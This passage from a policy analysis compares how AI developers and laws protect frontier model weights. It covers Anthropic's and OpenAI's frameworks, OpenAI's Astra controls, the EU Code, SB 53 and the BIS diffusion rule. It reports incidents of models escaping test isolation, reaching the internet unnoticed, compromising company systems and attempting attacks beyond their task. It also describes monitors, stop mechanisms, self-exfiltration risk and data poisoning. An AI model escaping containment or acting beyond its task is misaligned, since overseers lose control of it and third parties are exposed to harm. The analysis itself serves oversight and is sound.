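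An argument is also harder to check than a list. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, and says that ideally outside bodies would judge which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make that decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve if the decision relies heavily on the risk that other developers already create.

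### Risk Reports and present security

Anthropic now publishes its arguments in Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report must describe the current safeguards, the remaining risk and why the benefits justify that risk. If the company later departs from the practices it described, it must track and report the noteworthy changes. This gives outsiders some record of exceptions, which the 2025 activation report did not provide.

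Anthropic's latest *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers models and practices up to 15 July. It rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. According to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that classifiers had been missing for eleven months.

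The gap affected contractors' platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also describes what appears to be the April 2026 breach involving Mythos Preview. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, and the route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic closed the route the day it learned of it and reported that nobody had taken weights or customer data.

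In both cases, the weights stayed confidential but other protections failed. When the classifiers were missing, a safeguard was unavailable while the model kept answering, and a rating based only on weight theft would not have covered that failure.

Anthropic also lists weight security among its defenses against its own models, since a misaligned model might try to copy itself out of the company's systems. thezvi is not convinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from doing this. One reason for doubt is an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times before anyone noticed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published after the Risk Report, reports three incidents in which models broke into real computer systems because an outside test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic had deliberately turned off the models'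 cyber safeguards for the test. The models did not steal their own weights, but the incidents show that supposedly contained models can reach the internet unnoticed.

### The research threshold in November 2026

Outside reviewers have questioned Anthropic's account of automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk in the February edition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more favorable about the August edition. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

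On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic based this claim on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself.

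Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would have needed at least ASL-4 security before Anthropic could train or deploy it. That rule might not have applied yet, because the November decision was based partly on future models. Under version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to reach any particular security level. If a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold, Anthropic must complete an outside review of the report only if it has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge the report's conclusions.

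## OpenAI: security requirements for each model and workload

OpenAI ties its strongest safeguards to capability thresholds, as Anthropic did until February 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI found that a model in development might have reached a threshold for which it had written no security requirements. It then introduced requirements that depend on a model's workload as well as its capabilities, so they resemble the federal rules more closely than Google DeepMind's table does.

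### What counts as severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of the policy, defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. NIST's scale has no such figures, and a single death is enough for its top rating. An agency would rate the city's emergency-call system high-impact, but a failure of that system would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The company says it handles lesser harms by other means.

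OpenAI sets thresholds only for abilities that meet four further conditions. There must be a plausible route to the harm, the ability must be measurable, the outcome must have been impossible with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The three categories that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not fit the criteria, whereas Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons separately for further research, partly because it cannot fully study them without classified information.

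### High and Critical

Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a model at Critical creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" ratings because it had not used them in its decisions.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a threat without human intervention |
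| Cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or make a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

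A model at High in any category needs stronger security while OpenAI develops it. A model at High in biology or cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. If it is at High in cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misalignment before large numbers of employees use it. A model at Critical needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

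### The security controls for High

OpenAI requires the same security practices for every High model, whatever the category. They cover threat modeling, layered defenses, access, software development and suppliers, daily operations, and audits. Some are specific, such as multifactor login from company-managed devices and security staff on call at all hours. Others are broad principles, such as giving people only the access their jobs require. Several people should approve changes to critical infrastructure, and staff must be able to reverse them, which helps protect integrity as well as confidentiality.

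Because OpenAI has one set of practices, it avoids the problem of combining levels that arises in Google DeepMind's table. A model at High in all three categories gets the same security as a model at High in only one. OpenAI also says its practices align with NIST's catalog of controls and with FedRAMP, but it does not name a baseline. This leaves unclear how many controls the practices cover, because NIST's high baseline is more than twice as long as its low one.

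AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes version 2 as clearly better than its predecessor but calls the High standard "super vague". Under that standard, OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The commentator objects that this would be the right standard for any dangerous ability, so it does not specify how strong the High safeguards must be. The biological threshold is also unclear, because OpenAI does not say whether a model must help nearly all novices or only one in ten thousand.

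AI Lab Watch argues that nobody can judge a company's security from principles like these. It wanted OpenAI to name the attackers it planned to stop and those it did not, as Anthropic had, and to publish evidence such as the results of test attacks. This criticism is persuasive because OpenAI mentions only "external and internal adversaries", which could mean a careless contractor or a foreign intelligence service. An outside auditor who didn't know which attackers the listed practices had to stop could check whether they were in place, but not whether they were strong enough.

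The commentator also criticizes OpenAI for treating each test result as the least a model can do, since better methods may draw out more. The commentator argues that, for safety, a company needs to estimate the most a model might do, which requires a margin of error like the one in Anthropic's older policy.

### What OpenAI left open

OpenAI specified no security controls or other safeguards for Critical. It said it would "halt further development" until it had specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. This very strict default gave the company a good reason to write the missing standard early. But if OpenAI waited until a model reached Critical, it would have to decide what was safe enough when it had the most to lose by stopping.

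The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, recommends what to do about each model. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse that decision. None of these steps requires approval from outside the company.

OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable model with weaker ones. It must first rigorously confirm this and find that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. These conditions are stricter than Google DeepMind's, which allow security that only matches its competitors'.

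### Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI did not wait for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, so in practice it applied the kind of caution that AI Lab Watch had found missing from the framework.

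The company announced these measures:

- stronger protection and encryption for model weights
- isolated test environments, with limited access to networks and tools
- monitoring wherever Astra worked as an agent, including in training and testing
- recommended security controls for outside organizations that run high-risk tests

OpenAI also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. Only the first measure is mainly about theft of the weights. Most of the others limit what the model can reach or help staff notice when it does something it should not.

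OpenAI had a recent reason to worry about that, described in its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolation and compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

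### Requirements for workloads

The August 18 requirements apply to workloads, the separate computing jobs in which OpenAI trains, tests or runs a model. Workloads that run code written by a model now need stronger isolation from the machines around them, as does software that could be compromised while processing a model's output. For riskier workloads, OpenAI added barriers between them and both the internet and its other networks, designed to hold even if one component is compromised. It also began building automated tests in which its models continually simulate attacks on these barriers.

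How strict the rules are depends on both the model and the job:

| Work | Security | Required monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Any work with Astra | Strictest level | All use with tools |
| Cyber-related work with any other model | Strictest level | Reinforcement learning and tests with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Other work with a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Depends on the workload | Reinforcement learning and tests with tools |

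Either the model or the workload can require the strictest security if it is dangerous enough, so the rule works like a high-water mark across the two. A table based only on capability, such as Google DeepMind's, could not include the second row, where a less capable model gets the strictest security because of its workload.

The monitoring begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. It said the wider security changes had also caused large costs and delays for its research, and it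 moved safety research to the new environments first so that it could resume soonest.

### A partial halt

In 2025, OpenAI had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it stopped only the work that failed the new requirements. The company could defend this by arguing that it had not yet confirmed Astra's rating, or that the new requirements specified the safeguards. Neither argument is unreasonable, but a reader of the 2025 framework would probably have expected all development to stop.

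OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and used two that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

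The September announcement is the closest OpenAI has come to publishing a Critical standard. The safeguards it describes have to address both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model, which are a danger during development as well as after release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to defeat its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When a test gave the models a chance to attack systems outside their task, Sol tried in 56 percent of cases and Astra never did. OpenAI would offer Astra's most advanced cyber abilities only through restricted programs.

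These results show a large improvement, but OpenAI did not name a score that a Critical model had to reach, so the objection that "sufficiently minimize" is too vague also applies here. OpenAI also does not discuss theft of the weights in the announcement, which would let an attacker bypass all of these safeguards.

OpenAI promised on 18 August to revise the Preparedness Framework, but version 2 still appears to be the current edition. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no new edition among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. In May, the company had published a compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any leading reinforcement learning run continues. It described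 full safety cases as a long-term goal and said a framework for these practices was still in progress. OpenAI therefore had a Critical model before it updated the Preparedness Framework, although it had expected to make the update first.

It continues to use the old scale. The November models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are both at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra is at High for self-improvement. Keeping the categories separate shows this difference, but it doesn't change the security controls that version 2 requires, because both models already need the High controls for biology.

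### Research, internal use and external release

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the idea of different requirements for different settings to a model's whole life. It divides that life into three stages:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
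| Internal use | Employees use it for real work, outside those environments | Alignment, misuse classifiers and monitoring |
| External release | The company offers it widely to people and organizations | Alignment, misuse classifiers and investigations after the fact |

*OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

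OpenAI isolates models most strictly before the public can use them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese account, gives OpenAI's reasons. A research model has not finished its safety training or reviews. Researchers sometimes run models on a much larger scale than customers do, for example by setting 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem. Models in training also take huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

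OpenAI trains its leading models without live internet access, behind several barriers, and monitors everything they do. If a model reaches the internet anyway, the monitoring system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. Staff can also use a central system called Control Room to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

An incident in September shows why the automatic pause matters. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes that a research model had gained limited internet access, and a person began checking three minutes later. According to 日本時事新聞, however, the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule from August applied to that alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Most of the delay came before anyone used a stop button, so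 a faster one would not have helped much on its own.

Control Room also stops the output of leading research models if Control Room itself fails. OpenAI accepts this interruption to its research so that no model runs without a working way to stop it. By contrast, models on Anthropic's contractor platforms kept responding for eleven months while classifiers were missing.

Once employees begin using a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing this access, staff test how the model behaves and how easily monitors can detect bad behavior. They also add the same misuse classifiers that OpenAI uses for the public. OpenAI continues to monitor the model, especially for signs that it is leaking confidential data.

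Before a public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and reviews the alerts from internal use. Outside organizations also test its most capable models. After release, investigators can look for misuse spread across several accounts, which a filter that examines one conversation at a time might miss.

### The model and its setting

Federal agencies have always taken the setting into account because they rate systems instead of files, so the same document can be in a low-impact system at one agency and a high-impact system at another. In 2025, OpenAI did this in a limited way by requiring a new review if it significantly changed how people could use an existing model, for example by publishing the weights. The August requirements extend this to everyday research, so a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol needs the strictest isolation when it takes part in a cyberattack test, but not when it summarizes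 documents.

Setting security requirements for each model and workload is a sensible way to control what a model can do inside the company. It lets staff continue low-risk work while they fix a dangerous environment, and it would catch a risky experiment even if the model is below the highest threshold. Much of the purpose is to protect other systems from the model, a goal that the federal objectives of confidentiality, integrity and availability were not designed to describe.

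Protection for a model's weights should depend on the most dangerous thing the model can do, not on where it runs, because a copy stolen from a well-isolated research cluster is as useful as one stolen from the servers that run the public product. It should therefore not weaken when the model moves from research to release. OpenAI's framework supports this principle because its High controls depend on capability alone, but its three-stage plan puts less emphasis on isolation as the model moves to more systems and more people use it. The plan is compatible with the principle only if OpenAI keeps a separate minimum for weight security at every stage, and it has not published one for Critical models.

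Outsiders also cannot see how OpenAI classifies a particular workload, whereas a federal inspector can look up a system's rating and the official who approved it. OpenAI has published general rules and a few examples, but no list of workloads with their requirements. Its workloads also change much more than a payroll system does. An agent that begins by summarizing documents may start running code an hour later, and OpenAI would have to notice the change before it could apply the right level of security.

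## Laws that require security for AI models

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own security policies and can change them. Governments have begun to impose legal duties, but few of these resemble a federal baseline of named controls. A US export rule of January 2025 came close to applying such a baseline to model weights, but the government never enforced it. The laws now in force in Europe and California let developers choose their own level of security and mostly require them to explain or publish that choice.

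| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | US AI diffusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | More than 10²⁵ training operations | More than 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Seeking a special authorization for advanced chips, or exporting unpublished weights trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
| Losses covered | Mainly theft and unauthorized access | Unauthorized modification or transfer of unreleased weights | Confidentiality, integrity and availability |
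| What it requires | A security goal, with listed measures or equivalents | A published description of security practices | Named controls and a fixed impact rating |
| Status | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Never enforced; mostly rescinded in November 2026 |

Training operations are the individual calculations used to train a model. They are easy to count before anyone has tested the model, but their number is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

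### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes one way to comply, but developers can choose another, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). From 2 August 2026, the Commission can request information, seek access to a model or have it recalled, according to the same overview.

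A developer that signs the Code must set a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its defenses should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. It must also account for what the developer's models can do now and will probably be able to do later.

The Code's approach resembles RAND's scale more than NIST's because it starts from the attacker. The Code has no equivalent of Google DeepMind's table, so two developers with equally dangerous models could set different security goals. A developer has to include foreign intelligence services only if it expects them to attack. It must include insiders, but the Code does not specify how much access they have, so it is unclear whether a developer could exclude engineers who work with the weights every day, as Anthropic did in 2025.

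The developer must also show that the remaining risk is acceptable, though the developer writes the criteria. It has to leave a safety margin in case its tests miss something or an attacker gets around its defenses.

To reach its goal, the developer must meet 25 security objectives, each of which comes with at least one listed measure:

| Group | Objectives | Examples of listed measures |
|---|---|---|
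| General security | 4 | Multi-factor login, email filtering, regular software updates |
| Unreleased weights | 6 | A register of every device that stores them, 256-bit encryption, confidential computing where appropriate |
| Software and people with access to those weights | 4 | Limits on output rates, checks at least every six months on who needs access |
| Insiders | 4 | Background checks, isolated environments for models, checks of training data for tampering |
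| Assurance | 7 | Test attacks, outside reviews, rewards for people who report flaws |

The 25 objectives are far fewer than the 149 entries in NIST's low baseline, but 10 of them deal specifically with access to the weights. The measures span more than one of RAND's levels. Regular updates belong to SL1, and confidential computing first appears at SL4.

The insider group includes AI models as well as employees. A developer must guard against a model that exfiltrates its own weights or sabotages the developer's work. OpenAI wrote its workload rules in response to a similar danger.

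A developer can replace a listed measure with another that meets the same objective. It must justify the change in a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. The developer can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it. Unlike the official who approves a federal agency's changes, the AI Office does not have to approve the change first.

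In the Model Report, the developer must also explain how its measures meet its Security Goal and how far they follow recognized guidance. The Code gives RAND's report on model weights as an example of such guidance. European regulators now have a reason to compare developers against RAND's benchmarks, although RAND did not intend them as a compliance regime.

Under the Code, developers may introduce the measures in stages as their models become more capable, but the Code does not specify which capabilities call for which measures.

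### The exemption for weaker models

The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. It also ends when the developer publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them. Both exceptions make sense as far as theft is concerned, for the same reasons as Google DeepMind's similar ones.

The exemption is harder to defend for tampering. A hidden backdoor in a hospital's model is just as dangerous when a better model is available for free. The commitment would exclude the city's emergency-call model because its abilities are modest, even though altering it could lead to deaths.

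The exemption reflects the Code's focus on confidentiality. The main security commitment lists the risks of unauthorized release, unauthorized access and theft. Tampering appears only in the detailed objectives, none of which is specifically about keeping a model or its safeguards running.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies more narrowly than the EU's rules. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and that earn more than $500 million a year, counting affiliates. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, the capability thresholds they use, which the state does not set, and how they protect their model weights.

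SB 53 requires the developer's framework to describe how it protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). This gives integrity (modification) and confidentiality (transfer) equal standing, unlike the EU's main security commitment. SB 53 has no matching provision for availability. It also does not specify any controls or level of attacker, so a company could satisfy this part of the law by accurately describing weak security.

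The law requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This makes a company's promises enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise little. The company can redact details to protect its cybersecurity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Redaction is reasonable because a full description of the defenses would help an attacker, but it leaves outsiders with less to check.

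SB 53's definition of a reportable incident has a larger gap. Unauthorized access to model weights, or their modification or theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to a legislative analysis republished by California Compute (2025). A developer that discovered the theft of its most dangerous model would have no duty to report it under that part of the definition until someone was hurt, when a warning might be too late to help.

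For cloud providers that serve federal agencies, by contrast, FedRAMP's current definition of a reportable incident includes effects on the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). If a model were stolen, the authorities would learn of it earlier under a definition based on the loss than under one based on injuries.

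New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

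Audits would bring Illinois closer to the federal method. But if an auditor had only the developer's framework and no equivalent of NIST's list, the auditor could not judge whether the developer's promises were adequate.

### The AI diffusion rule

The closest thing to a federal security baseline for model weights was an export rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued it to let companies build AI data centers in more countries while keeping advanced chips and models out of China and other restricted destinations.

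The rule's security requirements applied to data center operators that sought a standing authorization to receive advanced chips, and to facilities that stored exported weights under a license exception. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) explains that the controls on weights covered unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The controls excluded models weaker than the best published one, much as the EU Code does. A developer that kept its weights in the United States had no duty under these provisions unless it sought the chip authorization.

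BIS required authorized data centers to comply with NIST's catalog of controls in a way consistent with FedRAMP High. It also named nine further controls, including guards on duty at all times, break-in attempts by testers, and a security operations center. Fewer than nine were new requirements, because one, on contractors' staff, is already in all three of NIST's baselines.

BIS also gave weights a fixed federal security category:

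SC = {(confidentiality, high), (integrity, high), (availability, high)}

BIS set these ratings for every operator, so no company could rate its own weights too low. It assigned proprietary training techniques the same category, although RAND later found reasons to protect those separately.

BIS rated all three objectives high, but a single high rating would have led to the same baseline under the high-water mark. The high rating for availability is also hard to justify for a research model that nobody outside the company uses. BIS gave no reasons for the individual ratings in its security requirements, so the ratings look more like a way to reach the strictest baseline than an assessment of the harm each loss would cause.

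BIS apparently did not consider FedRAMP High sufficient for weights, since it also imposed other requirements. Operators had to store controlled weights on devices that no other organization used. They also had to work out how fast each interface with access to the weights needed to send out data, and limit it to that rate.

The strictest rule applied to any interface through which someone could extract the weights in six months or less. If the weights take up *S* bytes and the interface can send *r* bytes per second, the test is:

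S / r ≤ six months

For a one-terabyte model, the limit is about 63 kilobytes per second. Any faster interface had to use a narrow, well-defined channel, such as one for sending the model questions and receiving answers, and the operator had to secure that channel against attempts to extract the model.

BIS planned to check compliance through an annual attestation from an independent assessor. The assessor had to be recognized by FedRAMP and have already completed a FedRAMP High certification. The physical requirements included having no windows in the core server areas and having either roving guards or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

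Operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet the main security requirements, but in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The requirements remained in the regulations for more than a year after that. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, still included them in late August 2026.

On 19 November 2026, BIS formally rescinded most of the rule, including the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The requirements for dedicated devices and output limits applied only to weights in that category, so they no longer apply to any weights. BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no record of what this approach would have cost or whether it would have prevented theft.

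One of the November rule's main provisions requires a license for advanced chips going to data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other restricted countries. This provision could make it harder for a thief in those countries to run a stolen model, but it does not require the developer to protect the weights.

### From legal duties to a company document

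OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 to meet its duties under both SB 53 and the EU Code. The document is OpenAI's full framework for California, but only a public summary of the one it prepared for the EU.

The laws made OpenAI consider a wider range of harm. In the new framework, OpenAI counts a single incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than in its Preparedness Framework. The company also includes harmful manipulation, one of four risks that every signatory of the EU Code must assess. It had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, and it describes its new approach to manipulation as exploratory.

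OpenAI's security section closely follows the EU Code. It groups measures under almost the same headings as four of the Code's five groups, leaving out only general security. It includes approval by several people to protect unreleased weights, a measure the Code does not list. It does not mention a register of devices that hold the weights, confidential computing, or checks of training data for tampering. OpenAI describes the list as non-exhaustive, so it may use these measures without saying so.

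OpenAI also promises to maintain the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of its critical assets, which include weights, training data and customer data. Few AI policies name all three federal objectives, but OpenAI does not rate them separately or explain which measures protect which objective. Readers therefore cannot tell whether it considers a poisoned training set as serious as a stolen model.

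The document also does not specify which outside attackers the defenses should stop. The EU Code requires a signatory to specify them in its Security Goal, so the AI Office may have this information even though the public has not seen it. California has no such requirement.

OpenAI also publishes the same security measures for all three risk tiers in the new framework, even though Tiers 2 and 3 for cyberattacks closely match High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. Someone who read only the new framework could not tell whether Astra's weights get more protection than those of a much weaker model.

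Some of the commitments would be difficult to enforce even if an outsider could inspect OpenAI's systems. For example, OpenAI states that it "may" monitor and log grants of access to unreleased weights, so not doing so would not clearly break its promise. The commitment on revisions is firmer because OpenAI must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

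## Rating a frontier model separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability

OpenAI's framework has no separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A worked example shows what they might look like and whether they would change a developer's choice of controls.

Suppose a developer has trained a model that could seriously help a novice make a known biological weapon. The developer also relies on the model to write training code, run experiments and screen data for the next model. Customers use it through a paid service, and a separate system monitors for misuse. The ratings below are this report's own illustration, and different ratings could be reasonable.

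Assessors first identify what the model can do and how that could hurt someone. They then determine whether a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would let the harm happen, rate the impact of that loss, and choose controls.

### From capability to harm

Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold states how much harm is acceptable and at what probability. Other dangerous industries use risk thresholds. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

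Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that AI companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that harm was. They warned that this could make the thresholds too strict, because malicious people might never get the model or society might build defenses against it.

Companies have been slow to estimate how likely harm is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, used in place of direct statements about likelihood and severity. OpenAI gives figures for severe harm, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it attaches no probabilities to them. One exception is the chipmaker NVIDIA, which, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, rates the likelihood and severity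 of harm in the setting where people will use a system.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the yearly harm from one kind of attack as:

expected harm = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is the result with the model minus the result without it. This added harm also depends on who can use the model, so the researchers multiply the estimate by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a service open to the public, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for published weights.

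Some invented figures show how this relates to the federal scale. Suppose that without the model someone attempts an attack once every ten years, with a 1 percent chance of success and 10,000 deaths if it succeeds. That is 10 expected deaths a year (0.1 × 0.01 × 10,000). If a stolen copy doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of success, expected deaths would rise to 40 a year, an increase of 30. If the chance of theft were 5 percent, the developer would be accepting 1.5 expected deaths for each year a stolen copy stayed useful.

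Staff set a federal impact level by rating the harm that would follow a loss. Better security reduces the probability of a loss. A risk threshold has to account for both the harm and its probability.

For biology, nobody can fill in the formula reliably. Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical threshold. AI models helped a great deal with finding and understanding information, but their measured help with the whole process was low and uncertain. In Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, but the next model, Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful. The trials were small, so these differences may be noise. Sophisticated biological attacks are also so rare that researchers have no record to check their estimates against.

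Researchers have more evidence about cyberattacks, including incident reports and tests in simulated company networks. Even so, Anterola and colleagues had to guess how much restricting access reduces the danger, and they describe their dollar figures as illustrative.

This uncertainty matters less for an impact level than for a risk threshold. A single death is enough for a high rating, so the invented estimate of 30 could be ten times too large without changing the level. But high is the top of the scale, so the rating cannot help the developer decide between RAND's SL3 and SL4. That decision depends on how much risk each level would remove and what it would cost, which again requires numbers that nobody has.

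Koessler and colleagues recommended a compromise. Companies would first decide how much risk was acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds, because tests of ability are more reliable than estimates of risk. They also worried that a company with a strict risk threshold would be tempted to produce low estimates. The compromise still looks sensible. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has since set out six steps for turning test results into estimates of harm, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, reports that the field has not agreed on what counts as the state of the art.

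### Fifteen ratings

The model's biological capabilities become dangerous when someone malicious can use the model without its safeguards. A thief could do this by stealing the weights, which is a loss of confidentiality. An intruder could do it by removing the safeguards from the service, which is a loss of integrity. An ordinary customer might do it if the monitoring system failed while the model kept answering, which is a loss of the monitoring system's availability.

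The developer's use of the model for research creates another danger. If someone tampered with the model, even without stealing anything, it could introduce a flaw into the code or data used to train its successor.

The ratings in the table use NIST's definitions of low, moderate and high, and cover harm to anyone, including people who have never used the model.

| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
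|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | **High:** a thief could run the model without safeguards, permanently | **High:** an altered model could mislead its users and damage the models it helps build | **Moderate:** the developer could use an older model while it recovered or retrained this one |
| Training data and pipeline | **Moderate:** disclosure would help competitors and show attackers how the data filters work | **High:** poisoned data or code could plant a backdoor in this model and later ones | **Moderate:** training would stop, but the finished model would still work |
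| Algorithmic insights | **Moderate:** a rival could train better models, but only with enough chips, data and engineers | **Low:** a false result would waste experiments until someone failed to reproduce it | **Low:** several researchers know each technique and could write it down again |
| Model service | **Moderate:** customers' conversations contain private and business information | **High:** an intruder could remove safeguards or send harmful answers to many people | **Moderate:** customers and researchers would lose work but could use another model |
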